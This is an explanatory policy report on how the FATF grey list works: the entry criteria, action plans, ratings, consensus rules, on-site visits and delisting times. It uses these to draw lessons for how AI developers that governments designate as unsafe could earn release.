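# How AI developers designated as unsafe could earn release: lessons from the FATF grey list

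## What is the grey list, and what would count as one for AI developers?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Three times a year it publishes a list of countries whose controls have serious weaknesses and whose governments have agreed to fix them by set dates. FATF calls these countries "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", but the list is commonly known as the grey list. A country comes off the list when it completes its agreed reforms. Governments have begun to make comparable decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) developers, declaring a company or one of its models unsafe, noncompliant or a security risk. Each such decision raises the question of what the developer must do to have it lifted, which FATF has faced with listed countries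 since 2000.

### Money laundering controls and the body behind them

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as lawful income. A drug trafficker might run cash through a restaurant's till, or have a foreign company buy a flat and later sell it. Governments try to prevent this largely by requiring private firms to help. Banks have to establish who their customers are, watch for transactions that make no sense for a given customer, and report them to a government office, the financial intelligence unit, which analyses the reports and passes the useful ones to the police. Estate agents, lawyers, accountants and casinos have similar duties in many countries. Much the same rules are used against the financing of terrorism, where the money may come from legal sources and only its purpose is criminal.

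FATF says it singles countries out because criminals can send money through the weakest jurisdiction and from there into everyone else's banks. A country with good controls is therefore still exposed if its neighbour has none.

The Group of Seven large economies created FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989, at first to examine how launderers used the banking system. FATF has no founding treaty, and its standards, the FATF Recommendations, are not legally binding, as Sara De Vido notes in a legal commentary, Oxford International Organizations' *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015). FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), which ministers approved, still disclaims any intention to create legal rights or obligations.

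By FATF's count, over 200 jurisdictions, including places such as Hong Kong and the British Virgin Islands as well as countries, have nonetheless committed themselves to the Recommendations. Only a minority are FATF members with a direct say in its decisions. In 2019 FATF had 36 member jurisdictions and two member organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council, while most other countries took part through nine regional bodies built on the same model. The members meet as a plenary, normally in February, June and October, and decide by consensus. De Vido judges that this informal arrangement has still produced an effective compliance mechanism, with a concrete influence on the laws that countries pass. The public lists are a large part of what makes it effective.

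### Grey list and black list

A country is on the grey list when FATF has found what it calls strategic deficiencies in the country's controls and the government has made a high-level political commitment to resolve them. The agreed list of reforms and deadlines is called the action plan. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), the list of 19 June, included 22 countries, among them Kenya, Bolivia, Vietnam and Monaco. On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reproduces the notice of the change that the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) gave American financial institutions. The notice mentioned no additions, which would leave 18 countries on the list.

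Removal from the grey list, or delisting, means that a country has dealt with all or nearly all of the items in its action plan, as FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* requires, and that inspectors on an on-site visit have confirmed the reforms are in place and being sustained. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026), a Reuters report, described the decision as "a clean bill of health" for the four, which is too generous because a country can meet these conditions and still have plenty of money laundering.

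In its grey-list statement, FATF (2026) explicitly does not call for enhanced due diligence on a country merely because it is grey-listed. Enhanced due diligence means that a bank asks a customer more questions, such as where the money came from, and watches the account more closely. FATF also rejects de-risking, which means cutting off whole groups of customers or countries instead of managing the risk of each. It asks only that governments take the published weaknesses into account in their own risk analysis.

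Others decide for themselves how to respond to a grey-listing. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, warns that they may read it as a sign of high risk, with economic consequences for the country. In its notice, FinCEN takes a mild step, asking American institutions to consider FATF's stance when they review their own policies. A grey-listing can therefore hurt a country even though FATF has prescribed no penalty. Anyone designing a list for AI developers should expect that its actual consequences may differ greatly from the official ones.

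The black list, formally "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action", consists of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. For these countries, FATF does ask the rest of the world to act. *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) calls only for enhanced due diligence on Myanmar, but for countermeasures, which restrict business outright, against North Korea and Iran. For example, governments are to close branches of North Korean banks on their territory and end the correspondent relationships through which those banks make payments abroad. U4 describes these measures as mandated sanctions, which is a fair description of the pressure, though FATF cannot impose anything itself and relies on governments to carry out its calls.

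A country that fails to complete its action plan can be moved from the grey list to the black list. Myanmar committed to reforms in February 2020, and its plan expired in September 2021. In October 2022, with most items still unaddressed, FATF called for enhanced due diligence.

### Laws on paper and laws that work

Most listings start from a mutual evaluation, a peer review in which assessors from other countries examine a country's laws and results. FATF grades the two separately. The technical compliance grade covers whether the required laws, rules and institutions exist, and the effectiveness grade covers whether they produce the intended results.

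Launderers, for example, like companies because a company can hold a bank account or a villa in its own name, hiding the beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls the company. A country could pass a law requiring every company to register its beneficial owner, set up the register and provide for fines. An assessor reading its laws could then find nothing missing, and the country would do well on technical compliance.

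A country with the same law can still fail on effectiveness. Suppose a detective asks the registry who owns the shell company that bought a villa. The answer might take eight months. Or it might come the same afternoon but name the owner's driver, who signed a form without reading it, because nobody at the registry checks what companies file and nobody has ever been fined for filing a false name.

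This distinction appears throughout real action plans, and a new statute would not be enough to meet any of the following demands. FATF's remaining demands on Kuwait include making sure that the ownership information in its registry is accurate, and applying sanctions where it is not. Angola has to ensure that its authorities get adequate, accurate and timely access to such information. Bolivia has to ensure that breaches of the ownership rules are sanctioned.

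The difficulty is widespread. In the 2019 mandate, FATF's ministers conceded that few countries had fully demonstrated that accurate and timely ownership information was available to their authorities. They also described FATF as the first global standard-setter to assess both whether countries have frameworks and how well they implement them, and called this work "unprecedented and challenging". An assessor can verify that a law exists by reading it, but to verify that an ownership register is accurate, she has to compare its entries with the true ownership, which the owners are hiding.

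That asymmetry encourages box-ticking, where a country meets the wording of a condition without reducing the risk behind it. An AI developer could likewise adopt a written policy of testing models for dangerous abilities before release, appoint a responsible officer and file its reports on time, yet run tests too weak to find anything.

### The list before this one

The grey list replaced a cruder process for identifying "non-cooperative countries and territories", which FATF set out in February 2000. According to FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*, officials from its member governments chose places to review based on their own experience, assessed each one's laws against 25 criteria, sent it a draft report for comment and discussed the draft face to face. They reviewed 47 countries and territories in two rounds and listed 23 of them (15 in 2000 and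 eight in 2001). They reviewed no new ones after that, and FATF removed the last one from the list in October 2006. The empty list does not prove that the process succeeded, because it would also have emptied if the conditions had been easy to satisfy on paper. The present process began in 2007. A country now usually enters it because of poor results in a mutual evaluation, and since an update in 2015 the review has considered effectiveness as well as law. FATF also now describes grey-listed countries as working with it, rather than as non-cooperative.

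### Three decisions that get the same name

For AI developers, a designation is a formal decision by an authority that a developer or model is unsafe, noncompliant or a risk, with consequences attached. The consequences can be a ban, additional duties or the loss of government customers. A damning report from independent researchers is not a designation, because the researchers have no authority to attach consequences, and neither is a company's own choice to hold back a model. The exit path is the conditions, evidence, deadlines and decision by which a designation ends. Release is the end of the designation, the counterpart of delisting.

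News reports tend to describe any designation as a government calling a company or a model "a risk", but that phrase can refer to three quite different decisions.

In a breach finding, the authority concludes that a developer broke a rule. Italy's data protection authority moved against OpenAI's ChatGPT on such grounds in 2023. Because the decision concerns conduct, the natural way out is for the developer to correct that conduct and for the authority to check that it has.

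A risk classification implies no fault. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that general-purpose models trained with very large amounts of computing power pose systemic risk, however careful their developers are. Engineers classify dams in a similar way. A dam above a town is classed as high-hazard because people live downstream, and sound construction and good maintenance do not change its class. Likewise, a developer that carries out every duty attached to a risk classification should expect to keep the classification until the facts about the model change or the authority redraws the category.

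A government may also impose a security exclusion, which keeps a developer's products out of some uses because the government considers dependence on that developer dangerous. Several governments, for example, have barred the Chinese developer DeepSeek from official devices. The developer need not have broken any rule, and its model need not be more capable than its rivals'. The government may be worried about who owns the company, which foreign state could pressure it, or what the company might do with the data. Some of the evidence may be secret. The developer may also be unable to remove the cause if the concern is the country where it has its headquarters, because testing can't change that.

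Confusing these kinds of decision does practical harm. A hospital that mistakes a risk classification for a breach finding may drop a well-run supplier. A developer under a security exclusion may spend heavily on safety evaluations that don't address the government's reason for excluding it. The confusion is worst when an authority uses one kind of decision for the purpose of another, such as a security exclusion to punish a developer in a dispute over conduct, because then nobody can tell which facts would have to change for the designation to end. A single case can involve more than one kind of decision, but each still needs its own exit path.

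The grey list is closest to a breach finding, except that the rules are not binding law and the country has agreed to the remedy. Its counterpart for AI would be a public statement that a named developer has specific failings, has agreed to correct them by set dates, and will come off the list once the authority has verified the corrections. A risk classification would not count, because it identifies no failings to correct. A security exclusion looks more like the black list, which does not set out a way off for every country. Iran and Myanmar have action plans, and FATF has stated that each will stay on the list until it completes its plan. The June 2026 statement sets out countermeasures for North Korea but no plan.

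### Why the way out matters

FATF says it names countries publicly to warn others about the risk and to put pressure on the countries themselves, which will want to maintain their position in the global economy. The pressure works only if a country has a way off the list, whereas a warning can work without one as long as it remains true.

A designation gives a developer no reason to reform if release is either impossible or too easy. If the designation will stay in place whatever the developer does, paying for better safeguards brings no relief, and the developer would do better to spend the money on lawyers or on finding customers in another country. If a promise and new written policies are enough for release, the developer will supply those instead, because they are cheaper than the safeguards. Releasing a developer too easily also withdraws the warning while the danger remains, so customers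 who had been careful stop being careful.

An open and demanding exit does not guarantee reform either. Iran has had an action plan since 2016, and FATF says it has failed to address most of it, even though countermeasures have been in force since February 2020. Some governments will prefer staying listed to meeting the conditions, and some developers may too. In those cases, and when a developer is excluded for a security reason it cannot remove, the designation has to be justified by the protection it gives others. An authority that wants only protection can defend a designation with no end date, but it should not then present the designation as an incentive to improve.

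## How does a country get onto the grey list and off it?

FATF presents the grey list as an incentive, so a country needs to know in advance what will put it on the list and what will take it off. FATF (2024) sets this out in the October 2024 version of its *Procedures for the FATF AML/CFT/CPF Mutual Evaluations, Follow-Up and ICRG*. AML/CFT/CPF refers to measures against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. The International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG) is the FATF body that oversees countries on the list or at risk of joining it. Its four regional subgroups, which FATF calls joint groups, do most of the detailed work. They cover Africa and the Middle East, the Americas, Asia and the Pacific, and Europe and Eurasia.

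### Entry by the numbers

In a mutual evaluation, the assessors grade technical compliance on each of the 40 FATF Recommendations, as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They grade effectiveness on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities actually investigate and prosecute money laundering, as high, substantial, moderate or low. The plenary then refers the country to the review group if its grades meet any one of these tests:

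- It has 15 or more technical grades of partially compliant or non-compliant.
- It has one of those two grades on at least three of six core Recommendations, which concern the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, the freezing of terrorists' assets, customer checks, record-keeping and the reporting of suspicious transactions.
- It has a low or moderate grade on nine or more outcomes, with at least two of them low.
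- It has a low grade on six or more outcomes.

One test is enough to send a country to the review group, so a country with flawless laws still goes there if the assessors judge six outcomes to be low.

Applying the tests takes only simple arithmetic, but the grades depend on the assessors' judgement. Suppose they grade a country low on five outcomes, moderate on three and substantial on the rest. It passes both effectiveness tests. If they had judged its prosecutors slightly more harshly and lowered one moderate grade to low, the country would have had six lows and been referred.

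A country can also enter by nomination. Any delegation to FATF or one of its regional bodies can nominate a country for review if the delegation has "direct and specific knowledge" of a serious problem. The problem might be a substantial threat of money laundering, laws that appear to miss important parts of the standards, backsliding since the last evaluation, or consistent failure to help other countries with their inquiries. The delegation must write to FATF's secretariat at least a month before the review group's next meeting and attach supporting material, such as concrete cases. The review group then makes a recommendation, and the plenary decides.

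A country can't avoid review by refusing to be examined. If it stays out of both FATF and the regional bodies, or won't allow timely publication of its evaluation, it is subject to review for that reason alone.

### Which countries get priority

FATF gives priority to countries whose failures could do most damage to the international financial system. A referred country moves to active review, the stage that can end in listing, only if it meets one of three conditions: it is a FATF member, the World Bank classes it as high-income (and it has more than two banks), or it has more than $10 billion in broad money. Broad money is roughly the cash in circulation plus bank deposits, and FATF uses it to measure the size of a country's financial sector.

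The other countries go into a pool, where their regional bodies continue to monitor them. They can still be listed. The secretariat reports on the risks in each country at every plenary, and the review group can take up any of them at any time.

Special rules apply to countries that the United Nations classes as least developed. In its announcement of the October 2024 changes, FATF (2024) said that such a country would get priority for review only if FATF agreed that it posed a significant risk. The procedures reverse that default, because a least developed country above the $10 billion threshold goes into the pool only if the review group reaches consensus that it does not pose a significant risk. If the members disagree about a country, it would apparently face active review under the procedures but not under the announcement. FATF expected that its changes could halve the number of low-capacity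 countries it lists in the coming cycle of evaluations, but the effect may be smaller if the members often disagree.

### Two sets of rules at once

These entry rules apply to the round of evaluations that began in 2024. The older rules still apply to countries that FATF evaluated in the previous round or is still following up from it (FATF, 2013). FATF's regional bodies divide countries between the old and new rules in the same way, under FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2023).

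FATF's general page about the lists still gives the older criteria. They require 20 poor technical grades instead of 15, and give priority to countries with financial sectors of about $5 billion or more. The other three tests are the same. The newer rules are therefore stricter about gaps in the law but more lenient towards countries with small financial sectors. FATF will list countries under both sets for some time, because a country normally has at least a year after its evaluation before FATF can list it.

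FATF amended the newer procedures again in June 2026. The document's web page (FATF, 2022) mentions the amendment but does not describe it, and FATF's summary of that month's plenary leaves it out. Some thresholds and deadlines may therefore differ from those of October 2024.

### A year to avoid the list

The assessors attach a Key Recommended Actions Roadmap to their report, setting out the reforms they consider most important. Within a month of the report's adoption, the assessors and the country's officials meet members of the joint group for the region to make sure they all understand the roadmap's items the same way. For a country outside FATF, the joint group can also propose changes to the roadmap at this stage.

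The country then gets an observation period, normally 12 months, in which it can fix its problems without appearing on any list. A least developed country gets two years, unless the review group agrees by consensus that the risk justifies 12 months. A country that enters by nomination gets no observation period.

At the end, the joint group reviews the country's progress. If the country has fully or largely addressed every item, it leaves the process without being grey-listed. FATF can therefore obtain reforms from countries it never names, and anyone who judges the process only by what listed countries do will miss those reforms.

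If work remains, the joint group consults the country and revises the roadmap into an action plan. It can keep, reword or drop unfinished items and add others from the evaluation. It sets a deadline for each item in the plan. FATF then asks the government for a high-level political commitment to the plan. Once the review group has discussed the plan and the plenary has adopted it, FATF names the country publicly.

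The government agrees partly under pressure. It can negotiate the wording and the deadlines, but if it refuses to commit, FATF issues a harsher statement calling on members to have their banks apply enhanced due diligence. Joining the grey list is therefore the less damaging outcome.

The items leave much unspecified. In its June 2026 list, FATF (2026) asked Bolivia to ensure that investigators can use special techniques in money laundering cases, to supervise estate agents, lawyers, accountants and dealers in precious metals and stones according to risk, and to increase money laundering investigations and prosecutions "in line with the country's risks". Bolivia can't tell from this how many prosecutions would be enough. A fixed number would be easier to plan for, but a government could reach it by prosecuting couriers and leaving the organisers alone.

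### Reports and ratings

A listed country reports its progress to its joint group. If no deadline falls within the first two plenary cycles, it reports for every second plenary, or about every eight months. It can ask to report more often on unfinished items where it has made substantial progress. FATF requires a report for every plenary once the country has missed the deadlines for most of its items.

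Some countries put off a report, as Kuwait and Papua New Guinea did before the June 2026 plenary. FATF reprinted its earlier statements about the two countries with a warning that these might be out of date. A bank that uses the list to check a country's current problems may therefore be reading an old assessment.

Lead reviewers from the joint group analyse the country's evidence and propose a rating for each item on a four-step scale. An item is fully addressed when nothing remains to be done, largely addressed when only minor improvements are needed, partly addressed when moderate ones are needed, and not addressed when the country has done nothing or almost nothing. The country can discuss the analysis with the joint group face to face before the plenary meets. The country bears the burden of proof throughout, so if it has no figures showing that its inspectors visited lawyers, the reviewers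 need not assume they did.

Only laws and other measures in force by the deadline for submitting information count towards a rating. A bill before parliament does not count, nor does a regulation that a minister has promised to sign. FATF allows one exception, for a law that parliament has passed in final form and that will take effect by the plenary. An AI regulator with the same rule would not count a safety policy that a developer had announced but not yet put into practice.

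About a year after the government's commitment, the review group considers the country's progress as a whole. From then on, it can conclude at any time that progress is insufficient if the country has failed to fully or largely address a majority of the items by the agreed deadlines, has stopped cooperating, or seems no longer politically committed. The group does not have to reach this conclusion even when one of these conditions is met.

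### Two reports from an invented country

Valdora is an invented country with $40 billion in broad money. It belongs to a regional body but not to FATF. Its assessors give it 17 poor technical grades, enough for a referral under the newer rules but too few under the older ones. In October 2027 the FATF plenary adopts a 14-item roadmap for Valdora, and the observation year begins. Valdora deals with four of the items before the year ends. In February 2029 its finance minister commits the government to an action plan containing the other ten, and FATF adds Valdora to the grey list.

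Eight of the ten items are due in May 2030 and the other two in December 2030. No item is due within the first two plenary cycles, so Valdora reports for the plenaries of October 2029 and June 2030.

| Action item | Due | October 2029 | June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make all terrorist financing a crime | May 2030 | Not addressed | Fully addressed |
| 2. Require estate agents and lawyers to identify clients | May 2030 | Fully addressed | Fully addressed |
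| 3. Create a register of companies' real owners | May 2030 | Largely addressed | Largely addressed |
| 4. Ensure that the register is accurate | December 2030 | Not addressed | Partly addressed |
| 5. Penalise companies that file false owners | May 2030 | Partly addressed | Largely addressed |
| 6. Inspect estate agents and lawyers according to risk | May 2030 | Partly addressed | Partly addressed |
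| 7. Give the financial intelligence unit enough analysts | May 2030 | Largely addressed | Largely addressed |
| 8. Use undercover methods in money laundering cases | May 2030 | Partly addressed | Largely addressed |
| 9. Prosecute money laundering in line with risk | December 2030 | Not addressed | Partly addressed |
| 10. Freeze terrorists' assets without delay | May 2030 | Fully addressed | Fully addressed |

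By October 2029, Valdora has fully or largely addressed four items. Its terrorist financing bill has passed a first vote in parliament, but this earns no credit. The registry has the power to fine companies but has not fined any, so the joint group rates item 5 as partly addressed. Six items remain open, but none is overdue, and the review group has no grounds to find progress insufficient as long as Valdora cooperates.

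By the second report, parliament has passed the terrorist financing law. The law takes effect on 1 May, after the joint group's mid-April deadline for information but before the plenary, so it qualifies for the exception. If it had taken effect in July, after the plenary, the item would have stayed at "not addressed". The registry has fined 60 companies but is slow to collect the money, which is a minor shortcoming. Inspectors have visited the riskiest estate agents but no lawyers. Prosecutors are bringing more cases, but none of them concerns corruption, the largest source of dirty money in Valdora.

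Seven of the ten items now count as addressed, and one of the other three is overdue. Valdora is far from meeting the test for insufficient progress, but it is not ready to leave the grey list because the addressed items do not make up for the remaining ones. Its next report would normally be for February 2031, but it can ask to report on the remaining items in October 2030 if it has made enough progress on them.

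If Valdora had instead addressed only two of the eight items due in May 2030, six of its ten items would be overdue. It would have to report for every plenary and could face escalation.

### What happens when reviewers disagree

FATF takes these decisions by consensus. If the joint group agrees on a proposal, the review group passes it on to the plenary unless there is consensus to change it, and the plenary also needs consensus to change it. If the joint group cannot agree, the question goes to the review group and, if necessary, to the plenary. If the plenary can't agree either, the status quo holds, whether that is a country's place in the process, the rating or wording of an action item, or the text of a public statement.

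Item 5 in Valdora's plan shows the difference this makes. Suppose the whole joint group agrees in June 2030 to raise the rating from "partly" to "largely" addressed. If a hostile neighbour objects in the plenary, it will fail unless it persuades everyone else. Now suppose the joint group splits over whether 60 unpaid fines count as real enforcement. The secretariat prepares a paper on the disagreement, Valdora can add written comments, and the review group and then the plenary discuss it. If neither reaches consensus, the rating stays at "partly addressed", so the neighbour gets what it wants for as long as the disagreement continues, without having to persuade everyone else.

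The same rules govern whether a country gets an on-site visit and whether it leaves the list, so a split among members tends to keep a listed country on the list. A split can also protect that country, because adding demands to its action plan or finding its progress insufficient would also change the status quo.

In a joint group, the co-chairs follow FATF's internal governance principles to judge whether the members have reached consensus, rather than simply counting votes. The members are supposed to act as independent experts, though they can keep their governments informed of a country's progress.

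### From public listing to countermeasures

When a grey-listed country makes insufficient progress, FATF issues a separate statement about it. In that statement, FATF asks members to advise their financial institutions to apply enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risks, and must make clear that it is not calling for countermeasures. If the country still doesn't complete its plan, FATF "may" then call for countermeasures. The plenary can adopt a public statement only by consensus, even when the joint group is united. Enough determined objectors could therefore block the statement even if they agree that the country has made insufficient progress.

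FATF does not have to escalate its measures against a country at a steady pace. In October 2026, four years after calling for enhanced due diligence on Myanmar, it had still not called for countermeasures, according to the notice reproduced by Newsroom America. FATF can also warn a country without changing its listing. That month it put Vietnam on notice for slow reform but left it on the grey list, Ghosh and Strohecker reported.

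Relief can also come in stages. FATF will consider suspending countermeasures against Iran if the country ratifies and implements two international conventions, one against organised crime and the other against terrorist financing, according to *International cooperation*, a page from Finland's financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta. Iran would remain on the black list. It could therefore gain from partial reform, whereas a grey-listed country that has completed nine of the ten items on its action plan gets no formal relief.

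### The visit and the way off

Once a country has fully or largely addressed all its items, the review group recommends an on-site visit. Because largely addressing an item is enough, a country could in principle leave the list with minor improvements still to make on every item in its plan, as long as nothing more serious remained.

A team of at least five people from the joint group's process must make the visit in person. One or both of the group's co-chairs lead the team, which also includes at least three other members of the group and staff from FATF or the regional body. Each person should have taken part in the dialogue with the country throughout, know its action plan, and lead part of the discussions. The team meets the relevant authorities, people from banks and other private firms, and a minister or someone of similar rank. Where relevant, it also visits the offices of the financial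 intelligence unit.

The visit normally takes two days, compared with 13 to 16 working days for a full mutual evaluation. Valdora's visitors could question the head of the registry, ask bankers whether they find the register useful and watch an analyst handle a report, but they could not check thousands of company filings against the true owners. The visit is mainly a check on evidence that the joint group has already accepted. Because of the requirement for long involvement, the visitors know that evidence well, but few of them will be looking at it with fresh eyes.

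It is somewhat unclear what the visiting team has to confirm. Under the procedures, the review group should establish that the reforms are "fully in place" and are being sustained, and that the government remains committed to them. When FATF (2026) approved a visit to Algeria in February 2026, it said the purpose was to verify that implementation "has begun and is being sustained". A register that started operating last month has begun, for example, but nobody could yet know whether it will still be accurate next year. The public wording sets a lower standard than the procedures, and it is the version that banks and investors are likely to read.

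After the visit, the team writes a report. At its next meeting, the review group uses the report to decide whether the country is ready to leave the list, and the plenary makes the final decision. Removal can quickly follow a successful visit. In *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 17-19 June 2026*, FATF (2026) announced that Algeria had been removed, one plenary after FATF approved the visit. If Valdora's last three items reached "largely addressed" in February 2031 and its visit went well, it could leave in June 2031, 28 months after it was listed.

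After delisting, the special monitoring ends and the country goes back to working with FATF or its regional body. Assessors examine any remaining weaknesses at its next mutual evaluation, which now takes place on a six-year cycle. If the country repeals an important law or a court strips its investigators of their powers before then, the plenary can demand a report on the damage. Another delegation can also nominate the country for review, and FATF could then list it again without an observation year.

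## How many countries leave, and how long does it take?

Most countries that FATF lists eventually leave. By October 2024, FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions under its current process, publicly identified 112 of them and later removed 85 of those. The other 27 remained, 24 on the grey list and three on the black list. Since then, FATF has added eight countries to the grey list and removed 14.

| Plenary | Added | Removed | Total on the grey list |
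|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Laos, Nepal | Philippines | 25 |
| June 2025 | Bolivia, British Virgin Islands | Croatia, Mali, Tanzania | 24 |
| October 2025 | None | Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria, South Africa | 20 |
| February 2026 | Kuwait, Papua New Guinea | None | 22 |
| June 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq | Algeria, Namibia | 22 |
| October 2026 | None reported | Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Monaco | 18 |

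These changes bring the totals to 120 listings and 99 removals, if FATF counts a country again each time it returns to the list. None of the eight newly listed countries has left yet, so 99 of the first 112 listings, or 88 percent, have ended in removal. The list has also shrunk by a quarter in two years, perhaps partly because the previous round of evaluations is ending and the round that began in 2024 has had little time to lead to new listings.

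### Time on the list

FATF gives the month each government made its commitment, so anyone can work out how long a country stayed on the list. Of the ten countries that left between October 2025 and October 2026, Algeria was the quickest at 20 months and Burkina Faso the slowest at 56. The median was 32 months, and it stays the same if we include the four countries that left earlier in 2025. FATF decides only at its plenaries, so stays lengthen in steps of about four months. A country normally spends the last step waiting for the on-site visit and the final decision.

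A newly listed country should expect a longer wait than that median suggests, because the median covers only countries that have left and so omits the slowest. Of the eight countries FATF listed in 2024, four have left, after 20, 24, 28 and 28 months, an average of 25. The other four (Angola, Kenya, Lebanon and Venezuela) had already spent between 24 and 32 months on the list by October 2026. Even if all four left in February 2027, the average for the whole group would rise to 28 months, and any later exit would raise it further.

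The distortion is much larger for the list as a whole. By October 2026, six of the remaining countries had been listed for more than 32 months. Cameroon and Vietnam had reached 40 months, Haiti and South Sudan 64, and Syria and Yemen 200 (more than 16 years). A fair forecast for a new entrant is two to three years if the reforms go well, with a real chance of a much longer stay.

### The items that close last

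South Africa joined the list in February 2023 with 22 action items to complete. FATF's 2021 evaluation had described how years of high-level corruption, known locally as state capture, undermined the agencies that were supposed to fight it. By February 2025 the government had dealt with 20 of the items. The other two required a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions, one for serious and complex money laundering and the other for terrorist financing. FATF accepted that both were complete in June 2025, sent its inspectors, and removed South Africa from the list in October, after 32 months.

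Other countries got stuck at the same point. In October 2025, FATF's only remaining demand of Namibia was to show that it could effectively investigate and prosecute money laundering and terrorist financing. Four months later, after Bulgaria had closed the last gaps in its laws, FATF (2026) described Bulgaria's one remaining weakness in similar terms.

This is partly because of how long the work takes. A parliament can pass a law in one session, and a regulator can hire and train inspectors within a year. But a complex laundering case may require bank records from several foreign governments before prosecutors can charge anyone, and the trial takes more time after that. FATF also tends to ask for a "sustained" increase, which no country can demonstrate in a single reporting period.

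Algeria left the quickest of the ten, and the reforms FATF credited to it had no heading on money laundering prosecutions. This may suggest that prosecution reforms slow a country's exit, but Côte d'Ivoire had such a heading and still left after 24 months. Cameroon doesn't fit the pattern either. Between October 2025 and June 2026, FATF removed Cameroon's item on investigating and prosecuting money laundering from its list of outstanding work, while the items on supervising banks and managing confiscated property stayed open.

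Monaco joined the grey list in June 2024. By October 2025 it had three items left: penalties for firms that break the rules, prompt reporting of suspicious transactions, and adequate sentences for money laundering. It had settled the reporting item by February 2026, when FATF noted that all of the plan's deadlines had expired, and the two items on punishment by June. *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (Tanti, 2026) called this a preliminary pass, since the inspectors had yet to visit. Monaco left the list on 30 October, after 28 months (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*).

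Monaco resolved two items about penalties within four months of missing its deadlines. It has fewer than 40,000 residents, so a few fines and sentences may be enough to change its record. FATF's public summary includes no figures for either.

### Missed deadlines and added conditions

Other countries ran late, as Monaco did. Of the four that left in October 2026, all but Côte d'Ivoire had received a public notice that all their deadlines had passed. Bulgaria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had received theirs a year earlier. In each case FATF noted continued progress and encouraged the government to finish. A country that keeps making progress can therefore treat the dates in its plan as targets, but it cannot use them to predict when it will leave.

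The conditions change less than the dates. Between October 2025 and June 2026, FATF's summaries of outstanding work became shorter or stayed the same for most countries. Two exceptions show that the work can grow or change after a country is listed.

FATF first asked Bolivia to increase money laundering investigations and prosecutions. By 2026 it was asking for an increase in line with the country's risks, including cases based on serious crimes other than corruption and drug trafficking. Someone reading only the public statements cannot tell whether Bolivia had made progress on corruption and drug cases and FATF was describing what remained, or whether the reviewers had decided that the original wording was too easy to satisfy.

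Venezuela's case is clearer, because the new demand followed from something the government did after listing. FATF listed the country in June 2024, and that November Venezuela passed a law on non-profit organisations. FATF said it was especially concerned about the country's approach to overseeing non-profits and called on it to consider urgently whether parts of the law should change. FATF's rules require governments to stop terrorists from abusing charities without obstructing legitimate ones, so a law that goes too far can itself become a problem.

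Pakistan had a much harder time. It joined the list in June 2018 with 27 action items, most of them about terrorist financing, and a final deadline of September 2019. It missed that deadline but had dealt with 26 items by June 2021. The remaining one required it to show that its investigations and prosecutions targeted senior leaders and commanders of UN-designated terrorist groups. At that point FATF gave Pakistan a second action plan with seven more items, mainly on money laundering, which left it with eight to complete.

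FATF had grounds for the second plan, because other governments had nominated Pakistan for review before its mutual evaluation was complete and the first plan could not draw on the results. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, FATF's regional body, published the evaluation in 2019 and identified further weaknesses. When Pakistan received the second plan, it had known about these weaknesses for well over a year, but not that its release would depend on them. It completed the seven new items ahead of schedule, finished all 34 by June 2022 and left the grey list that October, after 52 months.

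Most countries now face less risk of this, because their action plans come from an evaluation that is already complete. The risk remains for any country that enters by nomination. An AI regulator could create the same problem by suspending a developer over one incident, agreeing on conditions for its release, and only then commissioning a full audit. The audit might well find serious faults, and the regulator would then have to choose between ignoring them and adding conditions to an agreement that the developer had nearly fulfilled.

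### Unable or unwilling?

Vietnam joined the list in June 2023 with 17 actions to complete over two years, as The Saigon Times reported. *Vietnam intensifies anti-money laundering efforts, pushing to exit FATF grey list* (2025), published by the country's banking association (VNBA), gives the ratings that Vietnam's central bank tracked. In December 2024, three quarters of the way through the two years, 16 actions showed no progress and the other was only partially complete. By October 2025, five months after the final deadline, only two actions had reached the standard that FATF requires for delisting, with one complete and one largely complete. Another ten were partially complete, and five still showed no progress.

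FATF took a firmer tone with Vietnam over the following year. In October 2025 it noted "continued progress" and encouraged Vietnam to carry on. In February 2026, and again in June, it strongly urged Vietnam to act swiftly. A week after the June statement, the government adopted a new national plan whose stated goals were to leave the list and safeguard national interests, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Vietnam adopts action plan to combat money laundering, terrorist financing* (2026). Ghosh and Strohecker reported that FATF put Vietnam on notice in October, 17 months after its deadlines expired. FATF had moved Myanmar to the black list 13 months after that country's plan expired.

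Vietnam improved its ratings on 11 or more actions in ten months, so it could probably have improved some of them in the previous 18 months. But the turnaround may have been less sudden than the ratings suggest, because FATF gives no credit for a law until it is in force. Officials could have spent those 18 months drafting laws and training staff without improving the ratings much.

The central bank also seems to have been short of resources. In October 2025 it proposed to concentrate on eight of the 17 actions. It chose three of these for their "high potential for positive assessment". This is a sensible way to use a small staff if the aim is to leave the list, but the ratings that are easiest to raise may not cover the largest risks.

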